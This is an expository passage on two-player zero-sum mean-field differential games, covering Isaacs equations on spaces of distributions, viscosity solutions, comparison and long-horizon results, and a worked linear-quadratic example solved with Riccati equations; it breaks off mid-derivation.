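When two planners steer a population, the value in Isaacs's equation is a function of the population's distribution. Cosso and Pham extended Isaacs's method to this setting for a wide class of games with private noise.

Their game starts at time $t$ from a random state $\xi$ and follows

$$dX_s = b(X_s,\mu_s,u_s,v_s,\nu_s)\,ds + \sigma(X_s,\mu_s,u_s,v_s,\nu_s)\,dW_s, \qquad X_t=\xi,$$

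where $\mu_s$ is the distribution of $X_s$ and $\nu_s$ is the joint distribution of the two controls. The payoff is

$$J(t,\xi,u,v) = \mathbb E\Big[\int_t^T L(X_s,\mu_s,u_s,v_s,\nu_s)\,ds + g(X_T,\mu_T)\Big].$$

The probability space can be read as the population, with each outcome as one agent. The random variable $\xi$ gives each agent's starting point, and $u_s$ gives the order it receives from Player 1 at time $s$. That order may depend on the agent's starting point, the noise so far and a random label attached to the agent. Because $\nu_s$ enters the equation, the orders that others receive can also affect an agent, as when a firm's costs depend on how much all firms are investing.

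Cosso and Pham define the lower value $V^-(t,\xi)$ and the upper value $V^+(t,\xi)$ with nonanticipative strategies, as Fleming and Souganidis did for ordinary games.

### The values depend only on the distribution

A function of the random variable $\xi$ may depend on more than its distribution, and the payoff under a fixed control does. Suppose half the agents start at $1$ and half at $-1$, the dynamics are $dX_s = u_s\,ds$ for one unit of time, and the payoff is $\mathbb E|X_1|^2$. If $\xi$ is the starting point, the control $u=-\xi$ moves every agent to 0, so the payoff is 0. Suppose the two halves then swap places, so that agents start from $-\xi$ but keep the control $u=-\xi$. The distribution of starting points is unchanged, but every agent ends at distance 2 from the origin and the payoff is 4.

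The values do not have this defect, because a planner who faces the swapped population can swap the orders too. Cosso and Pham prove this by relabeling the agents. Given a control for one population and an opposing strategy for the other, they choose the relabeling so that starting points, orders, replies and noise have the same joint distribution in both games, which makes the payoffs equal.

Such a relabelling does not always exist, and their construction does not account for this. Suppose one population has two agents at every starting point and the other has only one. In the first population, a planner can send the two agents in opposite directions, but in the second the planner cannot split a single agent. If the payoff varies continuously, the planner can imitate the split by giving different orders to agents who are very close together. The conclusion should therefore still hold for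 continuous payoffs, with an extra approximation step.

### Dynamic programming

With $V^-$ as a function of $t$ and $\mu$, the dynamic programming principle reads

$$V^-(t,\mu) = \inf_S\sup_v\Big\{\mathbb E\int_t^s L\,dr + V^-(s,\mu_s)\Big\}, \qquad t\le s\le T,$$

where $S$ runs over Player 1's nonanticipative strategies and $L$ is evaluated along the resulting motion. The players can stop at time $s$, look at the distribution, and treat the rest as a fresh game. The upper value satisfies the same relation with the roles exchanged.

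In an ordinary stochastic game the last term would be an expected value, $\mathbb E[V(s,X_s)]$, because the state at time $s$ is not known at time $t$. In the mean-field game private shocks average out, and the controls determine $\mu_s$. Cosso and Pham use this in their proof by treating the whole random variable $X_s$ as one point in an infinite-dimensional space and adding the accumulated running cost as a second coordinate, which gives a deterministic game with only a terminal payoff. A nearly optimal strategy up to time $s$ and a nearly optimal strategy afterwards can then be joined as in the classical deterministic theory. The argument does not cover common noise, which would make $\mu_s$ itself random.

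### Differentiating with respect to a distribution

The next step is to let $s$ shrink towards $t$, and for that one needs to know how fast $V$ changes as the crowd moves. Suppose every agent at $x$ takes a small step $\epsilon h(x)$. The derivative of a function $\vartheta$ of distributions is the vector field $\partial_\mu\vartheta(\mu)(x)$ for which

$$\vartheta(\text{distribution after the step}) = \vartheta(\mu) + \epsilon\int \partial_\mu\vartheta(\mu)(x)\cdot h(x)\,\mu(dx) + \text{smaller terms}.$$

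The derivative measures how sensitive $\vartheta$ is to moving the agents at $x$. For $N$ agents, it is $N$ times the ordinary gradient with respect to one agent's position, because each agent has weight $1/N$. If $\vartheta$ is the mean of a population on a line, the derivative is 1 at every $x$. If $\vartheta$ is the variance, the derivative is $2(x-m)$, where $m$ is the mean, so the variance is most sensitive to moving agents far from the mean, and a small move by an agent at the mean has no first-order effect.

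Pierre-Louis Lions introduced a convenient way to make this rigorous by replacing $\vartheta(\mu)$ with the "lifted" function $\xi\mapsto\vartheta(\text{distribution of }\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a random variable. Random variables with finite variance form a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with the usual geometry of lengths and angles, where calculus works much as it does in ordinary space.

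If $dX_t = b_t\,dt+\sigma_t\,dW_t$ on the line, the chain rule is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\vartheta(\mu_t) = \mathbb E\Big[b_t\,\partial_\mu\vartheta(\mu_t)(X_t) + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\partial_x\partial_\mu\vartheta(\mu_t)(X_t)\Big].$$

For the variance, $\partial_x\partial_\mu\vartheta = 2$, so noise of constant size $\sigma$ raises the variance at rate $\sigma^2$. For the mean, this second derivative is zero, so private noise has no effect on it.

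### The Bellman–Isaacs equation on distributions

Take the case in which the players control the drift $b(x,\mu,u,v)$, the noise level $\sigma$ is a fixed number, and the distribution of the controls plays no role. Applying the chain rule to the dynamic programming principle gives the equation for the upper value:

$$\partial_t V + \int\Big(\min_u\max_v\big\{b(x,\mu,u,v)\cdot\partial_\mu V(t,\mu)(x) + L(x,\mu,u,v)\big\} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\partial_x\partial_\mu V(t,\mu)(x)\Big)\mu(dx) = 0,$$

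with $V(T,\mu)=\int g(x,\mu)\,\mu(dx)$. The lower value has $\max\min$ in place of $\min\max$. At each instant the players face a separate one-shot game for the agents at each $x$, and $\partial_\mu V$ tells them what moving those agents is worth given where everybody else is.

A crowd version of the chase from the first section can be solved by hand. Pair off the pursuers and evaders, and let $X$ be the displacement from a pursuer to its evader, with $dX = (v-u)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$, $|u|\le2$ and $|v|\le1$. The payoff is the distance $|\mathbb E[X_T]|$ between the centres of the two crowds at the end. With $m$ for the mean of $\mu$, the value is

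$$V(t,\mu) = \max\{|m|-(T-t),\,0\}.$$

Where $|m|>T-t$, the time derivative is 1, and $\partial_\mu V$ equals the sign of $m$ for every pair. The one-shot game $\min_u\max_v\,(v-u)\,\partial_\mu V$ has value $1-2=-1$, and the noise term vanishes, so the equation holds. Every pursuer should run at full speed in the direction from the pursuers' centre to the evaders' centre, even if it has already overtaken its own evader. If the payoff were the average distance within pairs, $\mathbb E|X_T|$, a pursuer that had overtaken its evader would turn round.

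In that second version the pairs do not interact, so $V(t,\mu)$ should be the average of the ordinary values of the separate chases. Cosso and Pham prove such a formula for a single decision maker but only conjecture it for two players, because they could not show that knowing the noise from before time $t$ helps neither player. They do show that a smooth function $w(t,x)$ solves the ordinary Isaacs equation exactly when its average $\int w(t,x)\,\mu(dx)$ solves the equation on distributions.

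### Viscosity solutions

The value $V$ of the crowd chase has a kink at $|m|=T-t$, so it solves the equation, written as $\partial_tV+\mathcal H[V]=0$, only in the viscosity sense. This means that if a smooth function $\varphi$ touches $V$ from below at some $(t,\mu)$, then $\partial_t\varphi+\mathcal H[\varphi]\le0$ there, and if it touches from above, then $\partial_t\varphi+\mathcal H[\varphi]\ge0$.

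The inequalities follow from dynamic programming. Suppose $\varphi$ lies below $V$, touches it at $(t,\mu)$, and has $\partial_t\varphi+\mathcal H[\varphi]>0$ there. Then, for the lower value, Player 2 has an action that makes $\varphi$ plus the accumulated cost rise for a short time, whatever Player 1 does. Since $V$ equals $\varphi$ at $(t,\mu)$ and stays at or above it, Player 2 would secure more than $V(t,\mu)$, which contradicts the definition of the value.

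The test rules out false solutions. The function $|m|-(T-t)$, without the cut-off at zero, has the right terminal value and satisfies the equation of the crowd chase wherever $m\neq0$. But at $m=0$ it equals $-(T-t)$, which is negative for $t<T$ and so cannot be a distance. The smooth function $\varphi=-(T-t)$ touches it from below at $m=0$ and has $\partial_t\varphi+\mathcal H[\varphi]=1$, so $|m|-(T-t)$ fails the test.

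Cosso and Pham prove that $V^-$ and $V^+$ are viscosity solutions of the lower and upper equations, in the general case where the players also control the noise and the distribution of controls matters. They prove this both on the space of distributions and for the lifted functions. These are different results because a smooth function of distributions can have a lift that is not twice differentiable.

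### The generalised Isaacs condition

If the upper and lower equations coincide and have only one solution, the game has a value. Let $H = b\cdot p+\frac12\mathrm{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top M)+L$, where $p$ and $M$ stand for the first and second derivatives. The condition is

$$\inf_u\sup_v\,\mathbb E\big[H(\xi,\mu,u,v,\nu,p(\xi),M(\xi))\big] = \sup_v\inf_u\,\mathbb E\big[H(\xi,\mu,u,v,\nu,p(\xi),M(\xi))\big]$$

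for all $\mu$, $p$ and $M$. Here $u$ and $v$ are whole lists of orders, one for each agent, and $\nu$ is their joint distribution. When the coefficients do not depend on $\nu$, the optimisation splits into separate problems for each agent, and it is enough that Isaacs's ordinary condition holds at every $x$.

Dependence on $\nu$ can help the condition hold. The earlier game $dx/dt=uv$, with actions $-1$ and $1$, has upper and lower values $x+T$ and $x-T$. With $\bar u\,\bar v$, the product of the average orders, in place of $uv$, a planner can order half the crowd to play $1$ and the other half $-1$. The planner's average order is then zero, so the opponent's choice has no effect and both sides of the condition are zero. Splitting the crowd has the same effect as the coin tosses in the one-agent game. It does not help if each agent moves by the product of its own two orders, because the opponent's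 reply can depend on which agents received which order.

The weak point is uniqueness, which would follow from a comparison principle, a theorem that keeps one solution below another if it is below at the terminal time. In 2018 no such principle was available for these second-order equations on distributions, so Cosso and Pham instead applied a general theorem for equations on Hilbert spaces to the lifted equation. Ceccherini Silberstein and Tonon (2026), in *On Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations in the Wasserstein Space*, warn that lifting suits equations without private noise but works badly with private noise, whose lifted operator is singular. In the lifted equation, the noise must point in a direction independent of the current state $\xi$, so the direction has to change whenever $\xi$ does. The existence of a value in the noisy game therefore seems less secure than the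 viscosity property.

Several groups have since proved uniqueness directly on distributions when the noise level is fixed and the drift is controlled. Such results can also be used to prove convergence of the $N$-agent game to the mean-field limit. According to Ceccherini Silberstein and Tonon, one method adds an entropy penalty, which keeps the comparison at distributions where the squared Wasserstein distance is differentiable. These theorems use several notions of solution whose relations are only partly understood, so one must still check that the game's values are solutions in the sense the theorem uses.

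Even with uniqueness, the generalised Isaacs condition yields a value and not a saddle point. The viscosity argument supplies no optimal strategies.

### Reacting to the observed path

Djehiche and Hamadène's 2016 paper on mean-field control and zero-sum games gives conditions under which the game has a saddle point. It uses the weak formulation that Pham and Zhang apply to ordinary games, in which the random paths of the state stay fixed and the controls change their probabilities. A control that pushes upwards makes rising paths more likely. Both players react to the path they observe.

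This approach applies to a narrower class of games because, as Cosso and Pham point out, only the drift may depend on the controls and on the distribution of the state. Changing the probabilities of paths can create a drift, but it cannot make a path rougher or smoother, so the players cannot control the noise level. The approach also bypasses the equation on distributions, so it does not describe the value at every possible $\mu$ through one equation.

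### Correcting the orders step by step

Averboukh extends the feedback approach of Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin to crowds. The game has no noise, and a player updates the orders to the agents at finitely many times. Averboukh assumes compact action sets, dynamics that are Lipschitz in $x$ and $\mu$, and Isaacs's condition at every point. The agents move in a space with periodic boundaries.

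A function $\psi(t,\mu)$ is u-stable if it meets two conditions. At the final time it is at least $g(\mu)$. Before that, whatever constant orders Player 2 announces for the next stretch of time, Player 1 has a reply that leaves $\psi$ no higher at the end of the stretch than at the start. Averboukh uses such a function to build a strategy for Player 1 that keeps the payoff at most $\psi$ plus a small error, provided that Player 1 updates often enough. Stability for Player 2 is defined symmetrically. The game has a value, and the value function is stable in both senses.

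Averboukh also gives a procedure that converges to the value. It starts with the payoff Player 1 can guarantee with one set of constant orders for the whole remaining time. In each later round, Player 1 need commit only up to a chosen moment and continues from there with the guarantee of the previous round.

We can work out the rounds of the noiseless crowd chase explicitly if we ignore the periodic boundary. Suppose the two centres start together with time $T$ left. With a single set of orders, Player 1's best choice is to keep the pursuers' centre still on average, and the evaders run a distance $T$ away. If Player 1 may revise the orders once, the best moment is after $\frac23T$. By then the evaders are at most $\frac23T$ away. The pursuers can cover that distance in the remaining third, during which the evaders gain another $\frac13T$, so Player 1 can guarantee a final distance of at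 most $T/3$. Two revisions give $T/7$, three give $T/15$, and $k$ give $T/(2^{k+1}-1)$. As $k$ grows, this bound tends to 0, the value of the game. The distance $T$ with no revisions is the open-loop upper value that made the chase in the first section look odd.

A corresponding procedure for Player 2 approaches the value from below. In this example it reaches the value immediately, because running in one direction is optimal for the evaders.

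### One order for everybody

Moon and Başar (2020), in *Zero-Sum Differential Games on the Wasserstein Space*, also leave out noise, so only the starting point is random. Their equation is first-order because the term with $\partial_x\partial_\mu V$ disappears. They prove the dynamic programming principle using the same kinds of strategies as Cosso and Pham. They also prove a comparison principle when the dynamics and running cost do not depend explicitly on time. In that case, the values are the unique viscosity solutions of their equations, and the game has a value under Isaacs's condition. Moon and Başar present the comparison principle as an advance on the earlier treatment of the stochastic game.

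The players' controls depend only on time, so at each moment all agents receive the same order. Because the players minimise and maximise an average over agents, Isaacs's condition must hold for that average instead of for each agent separately. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (Wu, 2025) states this version of the condition explicitly, for a game where the starting position is random and neither player is told what it is.

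The ordinary condition at every position does not imply the averaged one. Suppose two positions are equally common and each player chooses action A or B. At one position the payoff rate is 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. At the other it is 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee 0 at either position taken alone, so the ordinary condition holds at both. But if each player must use the same action at both positions, Player 2 can obtain an average of ½ by moving second and copying Player 1's action, and obtains only 0 by moving first.

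Moon and Başar's payoff also contains a random target $z$, independent of the starting point, through a terminal cost $\mathbb E[g(X_T,z)]$. They suggest that it can measure how far the final distribution is from a target distribution. That reading needs care. Take the squared distance as the cost, cut off at a high level to satisfy their boundedness assumption. Apart from the cut-off, independence gives

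$$\mathbb E|X_T-z|^2 = |\mathbb E X_T-\mathbb E z|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X_T)+\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

A crowd that gathers at the target's mean scores better than one with exactly the target's shape. Rewarding a matching shape would require a terminal cost such as the Wasserstein distance, which is not an average over independent pairs.

These theories leave out private noise. Ceccherini Silberstein and Tonon prove that adding noise of variance $2\varepsilon$ per unit of time changes the equation's solution by at most $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, under regularity conditions on the solutions with and without noise. Their proof works with the equations and does not need a formula for the value of a control problem. A simple example shows that the rate cannot be improved. If nobody controls anything, all agents start at 0 and the payoff is the average of $|X_T|$, then the payoff is 0 without noise and $2\sqrt{\varepsilon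 T/\pi}$ with it.

### Long horizons

In November 2026 Bayraktar and Zitridis (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi Equations in the Wasserstein Space*, determined what happens to the value of such noiseless games as the horizon grows. Let $U(T,\mu)$ be the solution with horizon $T$. They prove that there is a unique constant $\lambda$, the long-run payoff per unit of time, and a function $V_\infty$ such that

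$$U(T,\mu)-\lambda T \;\longrightarrow\; V_\infty(\mu) \qquad\text{uniformly in }\mu.$$

$V_\infty(\mu)$ measures the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting from $\mu$. Earlier results of this kind on distributions assumed a single planner, which makes the Hamiltonian convex in $\partial_\mu V$. The new theorem also covers some nonconvex Hamiltonians, which typically arise when there is an opponent.

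The existence of $\lambda$ needs only quadratic growth and some regularity. Convergence of $U(T,\mu)-\lambda T$ needs an additional condition that substitutes for strict convexity. This condition makes the difference almost nondecreasing in $T$, and since the difference is also bounded, it converges. It also matters that the agents move on a periodic space, which is compact. Bayraktar and Zitridis give an example on unbounded space where convergence fails even for a quadratic Hamiltonian.

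They apply the theorem to the game

$$dX_s = \big(u_s+\chi(\mu_s)v_s\big)ds,\qquad J = \mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T\Big(\tfrac12|u_s|^2 - s_0\,\chi(\mu_s)|v_s| + F(\mu_s)\Big)ds + G(\mu_T)\Big],$$

with $|v_s|\le\rho$ and $\rho<s_0/6$. Let $\ell(\mu)$ be the average over the crowd of some function of position, such as local congestion, which is negative in some places and exceeds 1 in others. The crowd pays the excess $F=(\ell-1)_+$, and Player 2's influence $\chi=\min\{1,(1-\ell)_+\}$ vanishes when $\ell\ge1$. The integrand in Isaacs's equation is

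$$-\tfrac12|p|^2+\rho\,\chi(\mu)\,(|p|-s_0)_+ + F(\mu),\qquad p=\partial_\mu V(t,\mu)(x).$$

Player 2 pushes an agent only where the gain $|p|$ per unit of speed exceeds the penalty $s_0$, and this threshold breaks convexity. The upper and lower values are equal.

In this game, Player 2 can stay idle, which keeps the running cost nonnegative, so $\lambda\ge0$. Player 1 can move the crowd at a bounded cost to a place with $F=0$ and then cancel every push. Cancelling a push of speed $w\le\rho$ adds $w^2/2$ to the running cost, far less than the $s_0w$ that the push subtracts, so $\lambda\le0$. Hence $\lambda=0$, and the value itself converges as the horizon grows.

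### Unbounded actions

Player 1's speed in this last game has no upper limit, but Bayraktar and Zitridis rely on theorems by Cosso and Pham that assume the drift at the origin stays below one constant for all actions. They resolve this by showing that Player 1 gains nothing from very high speeds. If Player 1 cuts every speed above $R$ down to $R$, it saves at least $R$ in effort for each unit of distance that the cut removes. The other costs rise by at most some constant $C_T$ per unit, because they have bounded slopes. For $R\ge C_T$ the cut therefore never raises Player 1's total cost, so the game with unlimited speed has the same values as the game with speed limit $R$.

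The linear-quadratic game does not fit this argument or the general theorems. Its drift contains $B_1u+B_2v$ and its running cost contains $u^\top R_1u$ and $-v^\top R_2v$, which are unbounded because $u$ and $v$ can be any size. Cosso and Pham's assumptions exclude both an unbounded drift and an unbounded cost. Averboukh requires compact action sets, as do Moon and Başar. Capping speeds does not help in general, because quadratic costs become steeper the further the crowd is from the origin, so no single speed limit works for every starting distribution. The upper value can also be infinite, because the maximiser's actions are unbounded.

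## How is the linear-quadratic game solved?

The linear-quadratic game does not need the general theorems that exclude it. Its value depends on the population only through the mean and the variance, and school algebra finds the coefficients. In one dimension, let the representative agent follow

$$dX_t = \big(AX_t + \bar A\,\mathbb E[X_t] + B_1u_t + B_2v_t + \bar B_2\,\mathbb E[v_t]\big)dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

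and let the payoff be

$$J(u,v) = \mathbb E\int_0^T\Big(QX_t^2 + \bar Q\,\mathbb E[X_t]^2 + R_1u_t^2 - R_2v_t^2\Big)dt, \qquad R_1,R_2>0.$$

As before, Player 1 minimises $J$ and Player 2 maximises it. The term $\bar B_2\,\mathbb E[v_t]$ lets Player 2 also affect the state through the mean of its control. In the example of the two campaigns, voters would react both to the messages they receive and to how much the second campaign advertises overall. A similar term for Player 1 would change only the formulas for the mean, where $B_1$ would become $B_1+\bar B_1$.

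The coefficient $\bar Q$ can be negative. If $\bar Q=-Q$, the state part of the payoff is $Q$ times the variance of $X_t$, so it depends only on the spread of the crowd. Yong (2011) had a similar motivation in *A Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problem for Mean-Field Stochastic Differential Equations*, which treats a single decision maker who does not want the state or the control to react too strongly to chance. The solution to that problem requires two Riccati equations, and the game requires two for the same reason.

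### Splitting the state

Let $z_t=\mathbb E[X_t]$ be the mean and $y_t=X_t-z_t$ an agent's deviation from it. Split the controls in the same way, into $\bar u=\mathbb E[u]$ and $\tilde u=u-\bar u$, and likewise for $v$. Taking expectations in the state equation removes the noise:

$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = (A+\bar A)z_t + B_1\bar u_t + (B_2+\bar B_2)\bar v_t.$$

Subtracting this from the equation for $X$ gives

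$$dy_t = \big(Ay_t + B_1\tilde u_t + B_2\tilde v_t\big)dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

The coefficients $\bar A$ and $\bar B_2$ do not appear in the second equation because their terms affect every agent equally and so do not change any agent's distance from the mean.

The payoff separates as well. Since $\mathbb E[y_t]=0$, the cross term in $\mathbb E[(y_t+z_t)^2]$ vanishes and $\mathbb E[X_t^2]=\mathbb E[y_t^2]+z_t^2$. The same holds for the controls, so

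$$J = \underbrace{\mathbb E\int_0^T\big(Qy^2+R_1\tilde u^2-R_2\tilde v^2\big)dt}_{\text{deviation}} + \underbrace{\int_0^T\big((Q+\bar Q)z^2+R_1\bar u^2-R_2\bar v^2\big)dt}_{\text{mean}}.$$

Each player's control is the sum of a common order for all agents and individual corrections that average to zero, and the player can choose these two parts independently. The game therefore splits into two independent games, one over the mean and one over the deviation $y$ from it. The game over the mean has no noise. The game over the deviation is an ordinary stochastic game for one agent, except that the corrections must average to zero. The optimal corrections meet this requirement automatically because they are proportional to $y$, which itself averages to zero.

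Carmona and colleagues use the same split in their discrete-time game, which is why they have two conditions to ensure that neither player can make the other's control inadmissible. The bound on $\gamma\|A\|^2$ keeps the discounted deviation from growing, and the bound on $\gamma\|A+\bar A\|^2$ does the same for the mean.

### Completing the squares

Take the game over the mean first, and let $\Pi(t)$ be a smooth function with $\Pi(T)=0$. Whatever the players do,

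$$0 = \Pi(0)z_0^2 + \int_0^T\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Pi z^2\big)dt.$$

Adding this zero to the payoff changes nothing, but it brings the dynamics into the integral. According to *Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problem for Mean-Field Stochastic Differential Equations* (2023), completing the square is the most natural approach to such problems, and the paper begins with the same kind of step, to move terminal costs under the integral. After the derivative is expanded, the mean part of the payoff becomes

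$$\Pi(0)z_0^2+\int_0^T\Big[\big(\dot\Pi+2(A+\bar A)\Pi+Q+\bar Q\big)z^2 + R_1\bar u^2+2B_1\Pi z\bar u - R_2\bar v^2+2(B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi z\bar v\Big]dt.$$

Each control now appears in a quadratic expression of its own, and

$$R_1\bar u^2+2B_1\Pi z\bar u = R_1\Big(\bar u+\frac{B_1}{R_1}\Pi z\Big)^2-\frac{B_1^2}{R_1}\Pi^2z^2,$$

$$-R_2\bar v^2+2(B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi z\bar v = -R_2\Big(\bar v-\frac{B_2+\bar B_2}{R_2}\Pi z\Big)^2+\frac{(B_2+\bar B_2)^2}{R_2}\Pi^2z^2.$$

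The terms outside the squares are all multiples of $z^2$. They cancel if $\Pi$ solves the Riccati equation

$$\dot\Pi+2(A+\bar A)\Pi+Q+\bar Q-\Big(\frac{B_1^2}{R_1}-\frac{(B_2+\bar B_2)^2}{R_2}\Big)\Pi^2=0,\qquad \Pi(T)=0.$$

The deviation game works in the same way with a function $P(t)$ and the expression $Py^2$. The only new feature is the noise, which by Itô's formula adds $\sigma^2P$ to the rate at which $\mathbb E[Py^2]$ changes. The equation for $P$ is

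$$\dot P+2AP+Q-\Big(\frac{B_1^2}{R_1}-\frac{B_2^2}{R_2}\Big)P^2=0,\qquad P(T)=0.$$

If both equations have solutions on the whole of $[0,T]$, the payoff equals

$$V=\Pi(0)z_0^2+P(0)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_0)+\sigma^2\int_0^TP(t)\,dt$$

plus squares weighted by $R_1$ and minus squares weighted by $R_2$. The squares vanish when the players use

$$u^*=-\frac{B_1}{R_1}\big(Py+\Pi z\big),\qquad v^*=\frac{1}{R_2}\big(B_2Py+(B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi z\big).$$

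These feedback strategies form a saddle point. If Player 1 uses its strategy, the squares weighted by $R_1$ vanish whatever Player 2 does, and the remaining squares can only lower the payoff, so it is at most $V$. If Player 2 uses its strategy, the payoff cannot fall below $V$.

The argument relies on rules that respond to the current $y$ and $z$. If Player 1 instead commits in advance to the path of orders that $u^*$ would produce, a deviation by Player 2 changes $y$ and $z$, so the orders no longer match $-\frac{B_1}{R_1}(Py+\Pi z)$ and Player 1's squares become positive. Such fixed (open-loop) plans therefore form a saddle point only under a stricter condition, which the example below satisfies.

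The solution also fits the theory of games over distributions. For a population with distribution $\mu$ and mean $m$ at time $t$, the value is $\Pi(t)m^2+P(t)\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\sigma^2\int_t^TP\,ds$. The earlier formulas for the derivatives of the mean and the variance give

$$\partial_\mu V(t,\mu)(x)=2\Pi(t)\,m+2P(t)(x-m).$$

Player 1's order to an agent at $x$ is $-B_1/(2R_1)$ times this number. Because the value is smooth, viscosity solutions are unnecessary here.

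### A worked example

This illustrative calculation does not come from a paper. Let $A=\bar A=\bar Q=0$ and $Q=R_1=R_2=B_1=1$, with $B_2=0.5$, $\bar B_2=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $T=1$. Every agent starts at 1. Player 2's control is half as strong as Player 1's on a single agent's deviation from the mean, but $0.5+1=1.5$ times as strong on the mean itself.

In terms of the time to go, $s=T-t$, the Riccati equations are

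$$\frac{dP}{ds}=1-(1-0.25)P^2=1-0.75\,P^2,\qquad \frac{d\Pi}{ds}=1-(1-2.25)\Pi^2=1+1.25\,\Pi^2,$$

and both functions start from zero at $s=0$. Since $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.866$ and $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.118$, the solutions are

$$P=\frac{\tanh(0.866\,s)}{0.866},\qquad \Pi=\frac{\tan(1.118\,s)}{1.118}.$$

The sign of the quadratic term determines whether the solution is a hyperbolic tangent or a tangent. In the deviation game Player 1 is stronger, so the quadratic term slows the growth of $P$, which can never exceed $1/0.866\approx1.155$. In the mean game Player 2 is stronger, so the quadratic term speeds up the growth of $\Pi$, a tangent that becomes infinite at a finite $s$, but not before $s=1$.

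The optimal strategies are $u^*=-Py-\Pi z$ and $v^*=0.5\,Py+1.5\,\Pi z$. Player 1 pushes agents towards zero and Player 2 pushes them away. When both play optimally, the drift of the mean is $(-\Pi+2.25\,\Pi)z=1.25\,\Pi z$, so the mean moves away from zero.

| Time $t$ | $P$ | $\Pi$ | Mean $z$ | Player 1's order to an agent at the mean | Player 2's order to an agent at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
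| 0 | 0.808 | 1.839 | 1 | −1.839 | 2.758 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.560 | 1.938 | −1.084 | 1.627 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.286 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, Player 1 lowers the mean at rate 1.839 while Player 2 raises it at rate $1.5\times2.758=4.137$. Both players reduce their effort toward the end because there is no terminal cost and a late order has little time to affect the running payoff.

By contrast, the deviations have drift $(-P+0.25\,P)y=-0.75\,Py$, which pulls each agent back towards the crowd's mean. The variance at time 1 is 0.808, compared with 1 if neither player acted. So Player 1 holds the crowd together while Player 2 moves the whole crowd away from zero.

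The value is

$$V=\Pi(0)+\int_0^1P\,dt\approx1.8386+0.4477\approx2.286.$$

The mean also ends at 2.286, which is a coincidence of rounding. The mean part consists of 3.532 for the mean's distance from zero, plus 1.355 for Player 1's effort, minus 3.048 for Player 2's.

If neither player acted, each agent would be at $1+W_t$, and the payoff would be $\int_0^1(1+t)\,dt=1.5$. When both play, Player 1 lowers the deviation part from 0.5 to 0.448, while Player 2 raises the mean part from 1 to 1.839. If Player 2 lost its extra channel, so that $\bar B_2=0$, the two Riccati equations would coincide and the value would be $0.808+0.448\approx1.255$, so Player 2's advantage comes entirely from its influence on the average.

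With $\bar B_2=0$, Player 1's rule would be $u^*=-PX$, so each agent's order would depend only on its own state. With $\bar B_2=1$, the order also depends on the mean. For example, at time 0.5 the mean is 1.938, and Player 1's order to an agent at zero is $-(0.560-0.471)\times1.938\approx-0.17$. This pushes the agent below zero, even though zero is where Player 1 wants it. A small move away from zero hardly affects the agent's own cost, because $x^2$ is flat there, but it lowers the mean, which is where Player 2 is strong.

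### The matrix form

Sun, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Mean-Field Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, solve the game when the state and the controls are vectors. Their noise term is

$$\big(CX+\bar C\,\mathbb E[X]+D_1u+\bar D_1\mathbb E[u]+D_2v+\bar D_2\mathbb E[v]\big)dW,$$

so the size of the shocks depends on the state, the controls and their averages. The payoff may contain products of states and controls, with weights $S$ and $\bar S$, and terminal costs $G$ and $\bar G$.

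To write the solution compactly, stack the two controls into one vector $\mathbf u=(u,v)$ and put $B=(B_1,B_2)$ and $D=(D_1,D_2)$. Collect the weights on the controls in one matrix $R$ with blocks $R_{11}$, $R_{12}$, $R_{21}$ and $R_{22}$. Player 2's effort now enters with its sign, so in the scalar game $R_{11}=R_1$ and $R_{22}=-R_2$. A hat adds the barred matrix to the plain one, as in $\hat A=A+\bar A$. With the abbreviations

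$$\Sigma_P=R+D^\top PD,\quad K_P=B^\top P+D^\top PC+S,\quad \Sigma_\Pi=\hat R+\hat D^\top P\hat D,\quad K_\Pi=\hat B^\top\Pi+\hat D^\top P\hat C+\hat S,$$

the equations are

$$-\dot P=A^\top P+PA+Q+C^\top PC-K_P^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}K_P,$$

$$-\dot\Pi=\hat A^\top\Pi+\Pi\hat A+\hat Q+\hat C^\top P\hat C-K_\Pi^\top\Sigma_\Pi^{-1}K_\Pi,$$

with $P(T)=G$ and $\Pi(T)=\hat G$. The saddle point is $\mathbf u^*=\Theta(X-\mathbb E[X])+\bar\Theta\,\mathbb E[X]$, where

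$$\Theta=-\Sigma_P^{-1}K_P,\qquad \bar\Theta=-\Sigma_\Pi^{-1}K_\Pi.$$

If $C$, $D$, $S$ and their barred versions are zero, the equations reduce to the scalar ones, because $BR^{-1}B^\top$ then equals $B_1^2/R_1-B_2^2/R_2$. The value is $x^\top\Pi(0)x$. It has no variance term because all agents start at the same point $x$, and no $\sigma^2$ term because the model has no constant noise.

The equation for $P$ contains no barred matrices, so it is the Riccati equation of the same game without mean-field terms, which *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, 2020) analyses separately. The controls that correct individual deviations are therefore the same as if each agent were alone, however strongly the agents interact through their averages.

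Sun and colleagues start from the first-order conditions for an open-loop saddle point instead of completing squares. These conditions involve an adjoint process, which measures over time how a small change in the agent's state affects the payoff. They show that this process equals $P(X-\mathbb E[X])+\Pi\,\mathbb E[X]$, which is half the derivative $\partial_\mu V$ of the scalar game. Under a condition on the payoff's curvature in each player's control, the two Riccati equations have solutions, and the resulting pair of controls is the only open-loop saddle point.

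### Controls that interact

The scalar derivation completed a separate square for each player, which is impossible when the payoff contains a product of the two controls. Such products arise from $R_{12}$, and also when both players influence the same noise, because $(D_1u+D_2v)^2$ contains $2D_1D_2uv$. *Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game with Partial Observation* (2025) credits Yu with a two-step procedure for such cases.

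To see how it works, suppose the part of the integrand that is quadratic in the controls is $au^2+2cuv-bv^2$ with $a,b>0$. Completing the square in $u$ first gives

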